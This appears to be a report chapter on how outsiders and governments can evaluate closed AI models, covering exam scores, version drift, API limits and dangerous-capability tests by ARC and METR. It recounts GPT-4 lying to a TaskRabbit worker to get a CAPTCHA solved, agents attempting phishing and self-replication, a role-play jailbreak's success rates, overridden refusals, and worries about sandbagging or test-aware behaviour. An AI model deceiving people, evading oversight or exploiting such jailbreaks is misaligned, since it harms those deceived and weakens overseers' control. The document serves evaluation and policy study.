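OpenAI's API had two endpoints, or addresses to which programs send requests. The older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models used the completions endpoint, which continued any text and could return log-probabilities. ChatGPT's model and GPT-4 used the chat endpoint, which took a conversation and returned a reply without log-probabilities. Users complained about this in *Is logprobs being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

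According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning now available (and new GPT3 models)*, users could fine-tune only the four original GPT-3 models, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

| OpenAI models, spring 2023 | Endpoint | Log-probabilities | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | Completions | Yes | Yes |
| text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | Completions | Yes | No |
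| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | No | No |
| GPT-4 | Chat | No | No |

An outsider could therefore fine-tune only models that were well behind the frontier, though doing so was cheap. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's record of withdrawn models, lists davinci at $30 per million training tokens, so three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens cost $9. The same job cost $2.40 on gpt-3.5-turbo when OpenAI opened that model to fine-tuning in August 2023, according to the company's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*.

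OpenAI had added log-probabilities to its chat endpoint by December 2023, too late for the first round of government decisions. According to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), evaluators could get the log-probability of each token in the reply, and of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. That is usually enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer, but not for HELM's method of scoring each possible ending separately, which requires the probability of text the model did not write.

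### What an exam score measures

Exams were the best-known tests of GPT-4. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5's score on the multiple-choice questions was clearly above the 25% expected from guessing, but not high enough to pass. Three months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the whole exam, around the 90th percentile, and that GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th.

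Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure, but Martínez could not find a proper source for it. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and none of the references in OpenAI's technical report covered the figure. The closest match was a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so the same score ranks higher among them than among all candidates. On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

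Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking the exam for the first time. Their average score is about 287.6. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its spread from the pass rate in New York. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so GPT-4's distance above the average is:

z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

In a normal distribution, about 62% of values lie below that point. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Leaving them out gives GPT-4's position among those who passed:

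(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives this last figure as 48%, but its main text and tables match the calculation. GPT-4 did worse on the essays, which make up half the exam, than on the rest.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
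| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Even GPT-4's essay score is doubtful. The lawyers who graded the essays reported no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners. They compared the essays with good answers that Maryland had published without their scores.

The original researchers reject Martínez's lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His estimates for first-time candidates depend on several assumptions, but the July chart does not, and it alone shows that the 90th percentile was misleading. GPT-4 still clearly improved on GPT-3.5. Martínez's method puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at the 62nd.

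The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more basic objection in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They argued that even a correct percentile would be little evidence of whether a model could do a lawyer's job. A model has read so much text that it has almost certainly seen questions similar to those on the exam, so it can succeed with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Legal work also includes new situations, such as a recent court decision, where the training data is little help. Professional exams also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

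Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their real work. They thought interviews and observation should come before large statistical studies, because nobody yet knew which numbers were worth collecting. A labour ministry would have learned more from such a study than from any exam score, though the study would have taken months instead of an afternoon.

Exams are still useful for comparing models if evaluators use several. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4 scored at or above the 99th percentile on a biology olympiad semifinal but below the 5th in programming contests. On the writing part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, it did no better than GPT-3.5. Someone who saw only its bar exam score would have had little idea how uneven its performance was.

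### Did GPT-4 get worse?

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which were available through OpenAI's API. The results seemed to confirm the users' suspicion.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
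|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers identified | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Code that ran exactly as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code without the extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

The prime-number result attracted the most attention and is the least convincing. The researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime, and told them to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can do the task. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both would score 50%.

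Narayanan and Kapoor then tried 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them not prime. GPT-3.5 had changed in the other direction. In the replies that Chen and colleagues had published, they found that the March version of GPT-4 often listed the divisors to check and then answered without checking them. The test shows that GPT-4's apparent collapse was mostly a change in the answer it gave when it was guessing. It doesn't show whether the models could recognise easier cases, because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30.

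The scoring rule also caused the apparent fall in GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's ability to write working code. The June versions had started putting formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks in a revised version of the paper, GPT-4's result improved from 52% in March to 70% in June.

Such changes can still do harm. Software that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have stopped working. Evaluators had a similar problem with prompts. On another number puzzle, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 points in June. An evaluator who reused a prompt that had worked well in March would have underestimated what the June version could do.

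The results on sensitive questions mattered more to a regulator. The researchers sent 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer, and read the replies themselves. They then repeated the questions with a popular jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, here by asking it to play an amoral chatbot in a story. Between March and June, the attack became much less effective against GPT-4 but still worked almost every time on GPT-3.5. A government relying on the March tests would have been too pessimistic about GPT-4 by June. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 went from answering two of the questions to answering eight, but chance could explain much of that small rise.

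The most careful comparison in the paper used 1,506 questions from opinion polls. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of them changed between the March and June versions. Any comparison of two versions needs a check for randomness, so the researchers ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, far less than the change between versions.

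Average scores can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, as it corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

### Keeping track of the version

Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI offered snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model with a date in their names. For example, gpt-4-0314 was the March version. OpenAI could change which version the plain name gpt-4 referred to, even in the middle of a study, so evaluators who recorded only "GPT-4" had not identified the version they tested.

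Users of the ChatGPT website had to infer changes to the model from its results. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT through the year and found that its score for answering questions about a passage fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The researchers suspected an update but could not confirm it from the scores. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, he called the lack of release notes possibly the biggest story in the dispute. OpenAI acknowledged in July that a new version might do worse on some tasks, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported.

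The problem remained in 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

Even a fixed version of a model did not always give the same answer. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* cites reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied even at temperature zero. Researchers therefore could not detect updates just by saving a model's replies and checking later whether they had changed, because a different reply might mean a new model or only the usual variation. The survey recommends running the same tests regularly and comparing the results statistically. It also proposes that companies publish a log of every change to a model, with a code computed from its weights, so that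 researchers could match each result to an exact version.

### The withdrawal of Codex

Snapshots help only as long as the developer keeps them running. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its family of models for writing code, on 23 March. In an email to customers, which a user posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo instead. One user there replied that their prompts were over 5,000 tokens long, but gpt-3.5-turbo could take only 4,096.

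Losing access to Codex made it harder for researchers to check earlier results. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and said this was probably an undercount. If another team couldn't reproduce a paper's results with a newer model, it couldn't know whether the paper was wrong or the models were different.

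OpenAI partly reversed its decision after complaints. Altman wrote that the company had not realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Researchers had to apply, and OpenAI did not explain who would qualify or how long the exception would last. A spokesperson defended the original decision by pointing out that Codex had always been a free, limited trial. That was a fair answer to businesses that had built products on Codex, but it didn't help anyone trying to check a published result.

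The main Codex model, code-davinci-002, kept running after its official shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure on 2 June, more than two months later. OpenAI then set a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024, and Microsoft promised existing customers access through its cloud until July 2024 in *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. OpenAI also kept the first version of GPT-4 available to existing users for at least 15 months instead of the three it had promised. Outsiders could not have planned on these extensions in March 2023.

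OpenAI now gives much longer notice before shutting down models. On 1 October 2026, it announced that several models, including gpt-5.3-codex, would shut down on 1 April 2027. Six months is enough to finish most experiments, but if a study is published a year later, outsiders cannot repeat it on the same models.

### Whether closed models are worth studying

Some researchers concluded that scientists should not rely on closed models at all. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Willison, 2023) quotes an essay in which the language researcher Anna Rogers argued that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for scientific purposes. She proposed that nobody should have to compare a new method with a model that is not open and reasonably reproducible. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise suggested that researchers could avoid the problem by using open models such as BLOOM.

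Rogers is right about much of science, because a researcher who wants to explain why a model succeeds needs to know what it was trained on and be able to repeat the experiment. But a government also needs to know about the products people are using, and in 2023 these were mostly closed. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* puts their users in the hundreds of millions and describes the most powerful and risky models as also the hardest to analyse. An official could not have learned from tests of BLOOM how often jailbreaks worked on GPT-4.

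A test of a closed model can be useful even if nobody can repeat it, as long as the report gives the date and describes what the tester saw. The finding that the March version of GPT-4 answered 78% of sensitive questions under attack was useful in 2023, whether or not anyone can still run that version. It applied only to one version and one attack, and it couldn't show why the safeguards failed.

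Publishing a model's raw replies makes up for some of what is lost when the model is no longer available. Chen and colleagues had released their data, which allowed Narayanan and Kapoor to find that GPT-4 was skipping the arithmetic. If Chen and colleagues had published only the percentages, readers might still believe that GPT-4 had been good at recognising primes.

### Terms of use and a safe harbour

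Outsiders also needed the developer's permission to keep testing. API customers had to accept terms of service, and a company could suspend the account of anyone who seemed to break them. The Bard and Bing chatbots had no official API, and people who used unofficial programs to reach them risked violating the terms.

Safety testing made account suspension more likely, because a person checking whether a model will help with a crime sends the same prompts as a person planning one. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' rules against misuse, and the way they enforce them, discourage honest research. It asks the major developers to promise not to take legal action against safety research in the public interest (a legal safe harbour) and to protect the researchers from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour). These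 promises would come from the companies, unlike the legal protection that Anthropic wanted from governments.

Companies could provide the technical part, since those at DEF CON had already agreed to API access that would not trigger bans. Deciding who should get that access is harder. If people only have to say they are researchers, attackers can get in too. If the company approves each applicant, it can turn away its critics, and the Codex exception had shown how vague such a process could be. Approval by an independent body would be fairer, but someone would have to set up that body and pay for it. A government testing a model itself could get these protections more easily, by requiring them in a contract before it sent the first prompt.

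## Evaluations for dangerous capabilities and alignment

Benchmarks, red-teaming and API tests mostly examined what a model wrote in reply to one prompt or in a short conversation. Some researchers worried more about what a model could do over hundreds of steps if software let it run programs, browse the web and spend money. Their tests were the newest and least finished of those a government could have adopted in early 2023.

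### ARC's tests of GPT-4 and Claude

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that tested GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation, also tested Anthropic's Claude before its wider release. Its evaluation team, then called ARC Evals, became the independent non-profit METR in December 2023. The team focused on autonomous replication, which it defined as an AI's ability to keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), the team's leader, Beth Barnes, explained that most technologies do limited damage when they go wrong because a person has to decide to use them. A model that could run and copy itself without help would not have that limit.

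A language model only produces text, so ARC put GPT-4 in a loop with a simple program. The program sent the model a description of its task and tools, and the model wrote its next action, such as a command to run on a server. The program ran the command, added the result to the prompt and prompted the model again. The model could also write out its reasoning and delegate parts of the task to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, given a little money and an account with a language model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. According to OpenAI, the tasks included sending a fraudulent email to a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on the current server.

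People did part of the work when ARC tested GPT-4. ARC had no good way to connect the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser, describing pages and making the clicks it specified. Sometimes the model generated several possible actions and a person chose the most promising. Sometimes a person corrected a mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would then succeed. Barnes described this help as a way to estimate the most that the model might do. If it failed even with help, it would be unlikely to succeed alone, but success with help did not show that it could do the task alone.

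In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When ARC prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

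The exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie to suit the situation, but it is weak evidence that the model could act alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, notes that ARC's own report reveals "heavy human scaffolding". One conversation also can't show how often the model would lie.

ARC found that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. Barnes said that when planning a phishing attack, the model identified the steps but put them in the wrong order, sending the email before building the website it linked to.

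Along with this result, OpenAI reported that it had not let ARC fine-tune the model or given it the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for either. ARC published its own account on 17 March 2023, three days after the release, according to METR's list of its research. The team said it had not yet completed an authoritative evaluation of any model.

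### Four agents and twelve tasks

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), published at the end of the year, describes a fuller version of the team's method. The team built four agents, each a language model combined with software that let it act, and gave each agent one attempt at each of 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a consenting student's university login with a fraudulent email.

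| Agent | Model | Tools | Tasks completed | Partly completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Server commands | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4 before release | Server commands, web browser, copies of itself | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, March 2023 version | Server commands, web browser, copies of itself | 4 | 0 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | Server commands, web browser, copies of itself | 2 | 0 |

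The agents succeeded in nine of 48 attempts. All four found the password. At least one made a phone call through an online service, listed the BBC's most-read articles and looked up an election result on Wikipedia. None completed any of the other eight tasks, which included creating a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

The phishing attempt by GPT-4-delegate took more than a hundred actions. The agent researched the wrong person, someone with the same name as the student, and wrote a personalised invitation to a university event. It built an unconvincing copy of the login page, tried to sign up for web hosting with a made-up email address, and got stuck clicking the wrong part of a form. In another task, Claude-assistant had to ensure its own software would restart after a crash. It tested its solution with a command that would have shut the software down permanently if the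 researchers had not been running it elsewhere.

People supervised every attempt, checking actions that could affect the outside world and redirecting the phishing emails to themselves. The researchers wanted to measure what the models could do without their training to refuse, so supervisors also overrode refusals. When a model wrote that it could not complete a task, the supervisor changed the sentence to say that it would make a plan, and let it continue from there. This happened ten times in GPT-4-delegate's phishing attempt, or in about 6% of its actions.

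Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate themselves, because they had failed at considerably easier tasks. The researchers thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to self-replication without fine-tuning them. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models. They published the task descriptions and transcripts but kept the agents' code private, so a government would have had to build its own agents to repeat the tasks.

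### A framework for extreme risks

In May 2023, between ARC's first tests and the fuller paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that companies and governments use such tests in their decisions. It defined extreme risks as those of very large-scale harm, even relative to how widely people use the model. Examples include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, war between states, and people's widespread loss of power to AI. The paper left out the risk that a model does an important job badly, which existing tests of accuracy and robustness already addressed.

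Shevlane and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm, such as breaking into a computer network. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for example by breaking into a network when nobody has asked it to. They suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Releasing such a model would require very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

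The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and mentions early work on four of them.

| Capability | What a model might do | Early tests mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit security holes without detection | By OpenAI and its invited experts |
| Deception | Tell believable lies and keep track of what to withhold | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs or get them to act unethically | A DeepMind game, in development |
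| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence | None |
| Weapons acquisition | Help to obtain or build weapons | Experts' attempt to buy certain chemicals with GPT-4 |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps and adapt them | None |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems or speed up people who do | None |
| Situational awareness | Recognise whether it is in training, under test or in use | None |
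| Self-proliferation | Escape, earn money and run more copies of itself | By ARC |

In the DeepMind game, called Make-me-say, the model has to get a person to say a particular word without the person knowing the aim. The game tests a small part of manipulation and does not measure whether a model could swing an election. The framework described tests, most of which did not exist yet. A ministry that wanted to apply it in May 2023 would have found no questions to download, no scoring rule and no threshold for calling a model dangerous.

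Alignment evaluation was even less developed. The behaviours to look for included seeking power, resisting shutdown, pursuing long-term goals that nobody had given the model, and colluding with other AI systems. A model's statement that it has no objection to being switched off reveals little about what it would do if it could prevent it, so Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing many different situations. Some would be honeypots, designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. They also want researchers to study the model's internal workings, which requires white-box access.

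Barnes described a way to test training methods meant to make models safe. One team trains a model to be deceptive, with hidden reasoning about its deception and visible reasoning that seems kind. A developer who sees only the visible reasoning then tries to make the model honest. If the hidden reasoning is still deceptive afterwards, the developer's method does not work. To avoid creating something dangerous, the team could train the model to make snide remarks in its hidden reasoning instead.

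Shevlane and colleagues expected test results to come from three sources:

- Internal evaluation by the developer, whose staff have the fullest access and know most about how the model works.
- Research by outsiders to whom the developer gives access, probably through an API.
- Audits by independent outsiders, who would judge whether the developer could safely release a model or train a new one.

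They call internal evaluation irreplaceable and the supply of outside auditors underdeveloped. They also list 11 qualities that a good test or collection of tests should have. ARC's work in 2023 had some of these qualities.

| Desirable quality | ARC's tests |
|---|---|
| Covers many routes to extreme harm | Mainly one, autonomous replication |
| Brings out hidden abilities | Prompts, tools and human corrections, but no fine-tuning |
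| Examines a model's workings as well as its behaviour | Behaviour only |
| Can detect a model that is pretending to be safe | No method for this |
| Ranges from easy to hard | From searching files to phishing |
| Takes place throughout development | Versions from shortly before and after release |
| Does no serious harm itself | People checked risky actions and intercepted emails |

Shevlane and colleagues advised policymakers to track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, possibly through formal reporting by developers, and to invest in outside evaluators. Governments could also require outside audits of highly capable models and of developers' own risk assessments, and include the tests in rules on releasing AI. The paper also suggested a minimum period for testing before release, with guaranteed time for outsiders, and said that regulators or auditors might one day have to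 approve risky training runs. A guaranteed testing period would have been the easiest of these for a government to adopt, and it could have given ARC time with the final version of GPT-4.

### Measuring an ability before it does harm

The framework works only if tests can detect a dangerous ability before someone uses it. ARC's approach makes this plausible for tasks that break down into steps. The team worked out the easiest route by which a model could seize power, then tested the hardest steps, so it could look for the danger without a model actually seizing power. Shevlane and colleagues want testing to start even earlier, with developers testing smaller models before a large training run, forecasting how the large model will perform, and testing again at intervals during the run.

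Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged that sudden gains in ability make such forecasts harder. Long tasks may be especially prone to sudden gains because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole task, just as it can spoil a long answer under exact-match scoring. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of finishing a 100-step task, while one that is 99% reliable has a 37% chance. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the change may be less abrupt, but the calculation still supports the researchers' refusal to vouch for the next generation of models. They recommended testing models partway through training as well as at the end.

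Other abilities are harder to break into steps. For political strategy, the paper suggests looking at scores in forecasting competitions, but predicting an election is very different from winning one. Evaluators can also miss a danger because nobody has thought of it. For example, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it did when prompted to reason step by step.

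Testing may also cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues cite the deceptive messages to the TaskRabbit worker, and warn that a badly run test of self-proliferation could cause actual proliferation. Barnes said in June 2023 that ARC was forming a safety board, to which the team would have to justify each experiment before running it. On balance, testing before harm occurred was realistic for hacking and self-copying, where evaluators could score each step, but it was still mostly a hope for political influence.

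### What a failed attempt shows

Elicitation means using prompts, tools or fine-tuning to get a model to perform as well as it can. When an agent fails a task, either the model can't do it or the evaluators haven't found a way to elicit the ability.

The 2023 pilot included too few attempts to show whether the agents were unable to do the tasks they failed. At 95% confidence, one failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, and four independent failures with a rate of up to 53%. How the agents failed is better evidence. They repeated commands that had already failed, made up results, and blamed their passwords when the fault was in their code. These look like real weaknesses, but some might have been easy to fix. More than half of one agent's failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop, which Kinniment and colleagues thought small changes in settings, software or fine-tuning might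 prevent.

A comparison within the pilot suggests that ARC's lack of access to the final model affected its results. With nearly the same tools, the pre-release version of GPT-4 completed one task and the released version completed four. Fine-tuning may explain part of the gap, but the released version could also handle much longer texts, and with only one attempt per task, much of the difference could be due to chance.

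ARC had corrected the model's mistakes to try to allow for abilities it might have missed. Barnes also said the team had not found ways to improve the models much on the tasks it cared about. Later results also support ARC's conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that a newer model with suitable tools succeeded in none of 100 trials on replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps. If the trials were independent, that puts the upper limit on its success rate at about 3%.

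ARC was probably right that GPT-4 could not replicate itself in the hands of an ordinary user. The result is much weaker evidence about what a group could do if it had stolen the weights and could fine-tune them. It would also become less reliable over time. Barnes pointed out that a model's abilities might be very different after a year even if its developer did nothing, because other people would build better tools for it. She suggested giving auditors the base model and a fixed budget to improve it, then judging the improved version. The developer would have to predict how much more outside tools might improve the model, and face more frequent tests if its prediction was too low.

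A more capable model might also fail on purpose or behave well only because it recognises a test. Barnes thought evaluators could rule this out for some models by showing that those models reason too poorly to keep up the pretence. That argument gets weaker as models improve, which is why Shevlane and colleagues did not want to rely on behaviour alone.

### Whether results change decisions

The release of GPT-4 is weak evidence that test results guide decisions. OpenAI published the model with a statement that ARC needed to do more work before anyone could reliably judge its risks. The company can fairly answer that it ignored no warning, because ARC had found no dangerous ability, but this also means nobody learned how it would have responded to a bad result. Barnes wanted developers to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, as well as before releasing one, because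 using a model inside a company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

By 2026 at least one developer had set a written threshold based on something outsiders could try to measure. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress, to roughly twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra works at METR, which had just assessed the company. Cotra took no part in the assessment and read only the public version, but judged from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

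The public could not check much of this. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on missing evidence. METR had far deeper access than ARC had in 2023, but officials who read the result have to trust METR's judgement unless their government has legal powers to see the evidence.

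A threshold makes it harder for a company to explain away an awkward result. But Anthropic wrote this threshold itself, and outsiders who disagree with how the company interprets it cannot enforce their own interpretation. The case for testing is much stronger if someone other than the developer can act on the results.

### The authors' own warnings, and their employers

Shevlane and colleagues do not claim that evaluation would be enough. A model's danger depends partly on things no test of the model can cover, such as which tools people build later and how well society copes. They warn that officials may put too much faith in a good result and allow a risky release. Developers might also train models to pass the tests, by accident or on purpose, and the paper compares deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. It recommends keeping some tests private.

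Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a test, but publishing everything could be dangerous. Someone could fine-tune a model on questions written to measure weapons skills, or copy the methods that evaluators used to bring out a hidden ability. Even publishing only the result could encourage a hostile government to invest in a new kind of weapon. If developers shared results with each other, a company might also learn that it was falling behind and be tempted to cut corners on safety.

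A sceptic might also suspect that the paper's authors designed rules their employers could accept. Of the 21 authors, 13 worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose models they proposed to test. Another, Paul Christiano, headed ARC, whose team stood to gain work if governments required audits.

Some of the paper's advice would have been costly for developers. It includes compulsory outside audits, a ban on releasing models that pose extreme risks, delays to training after worrying results, and not promising customers or investors a release date. People inside the companies knew better than most what a test would need, and the paper's authors also included academics and researchers at policy institutes.

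This reply only partly answers the charge that the paper was soft on developers, because the paper leaves open who would set the danger thresholds and what would happen to a company that ignored them. A company and a regulator would be most likely to disagree on those points. A government could have used the list of capabilities with little worry about bias and taken advice on thresholds and penalties from people with no stake in the companies.

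### Time horizons and the tests of 2026

The 2023 pilot could measure how many tasks an agent completed, but not how fast agents were improving. METR later developed a way to measure that improvement. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Length here indicates a task's difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

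METR hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h / t)))

The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.7, the model should succeed on 50% of four-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Actual results are less tidy. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

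A full evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks. Evaluators spend part of that time checking whether the agent did the task or cheated. A government would have the resources for this, but it would need staff who can tell when a task is broken and when the agent has simply failed it.

METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and the best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow 32-fold in the 18 months a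 government might spend writing a rule.

The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. A larger set of tasks narrowed the range, but people had been timed completing only five of its 31 longest tasks, and METR relied on estimates for the others. The results became less certain as models outgrew the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6.

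Outsiders have also checked METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability.

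The November update also included tasks that require judgement, whose answers a computer can't simply check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however, and METR rated the newest as borderline above its bar on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Faisal notes that the speed of this progress is hard to predict because there were only a few such tasks.

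Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. Naam, an investor, used internal data that OpenAI and Google published. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and estimates based on METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those estimates from a different index of model ability instead of METR's tests, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that its horizons do not describe work that depends on knowing a company or its code.

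How much the gap matters depends on what a government fears. A labour ministry that took these results to mean that AI could do an employee's work for a week would badly overestimate how many jobs AI could take over. An agency worried about cyberattacks has more reason to take the number seriously, because breaking into a system is often a well-defined task, and the attacker can tell at once whether it has worked.

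## How much API-only access hid

In nearly all the tests that outsiders ran in early 2023, they sent a model text and read its reply. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little access for a rigorous audit. How much such access hid depends on what the tester wanted to find out, because someone testing GPT-4 through its API lacked four different things that people often discuss as if they were one.

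### Four kinds of missing access

An API customer could not see a model's weights or the activity inside it while it produced a reply. They could not tell from the text alone why GPT-4 gave an answer, or whether it would still behave well on inputs that nobody had tried. Tests of what the model wrote did not require access to its internals, so GPT-4 would have got the same score on the bar exam questions if Martínez had had the weights on his own computer.

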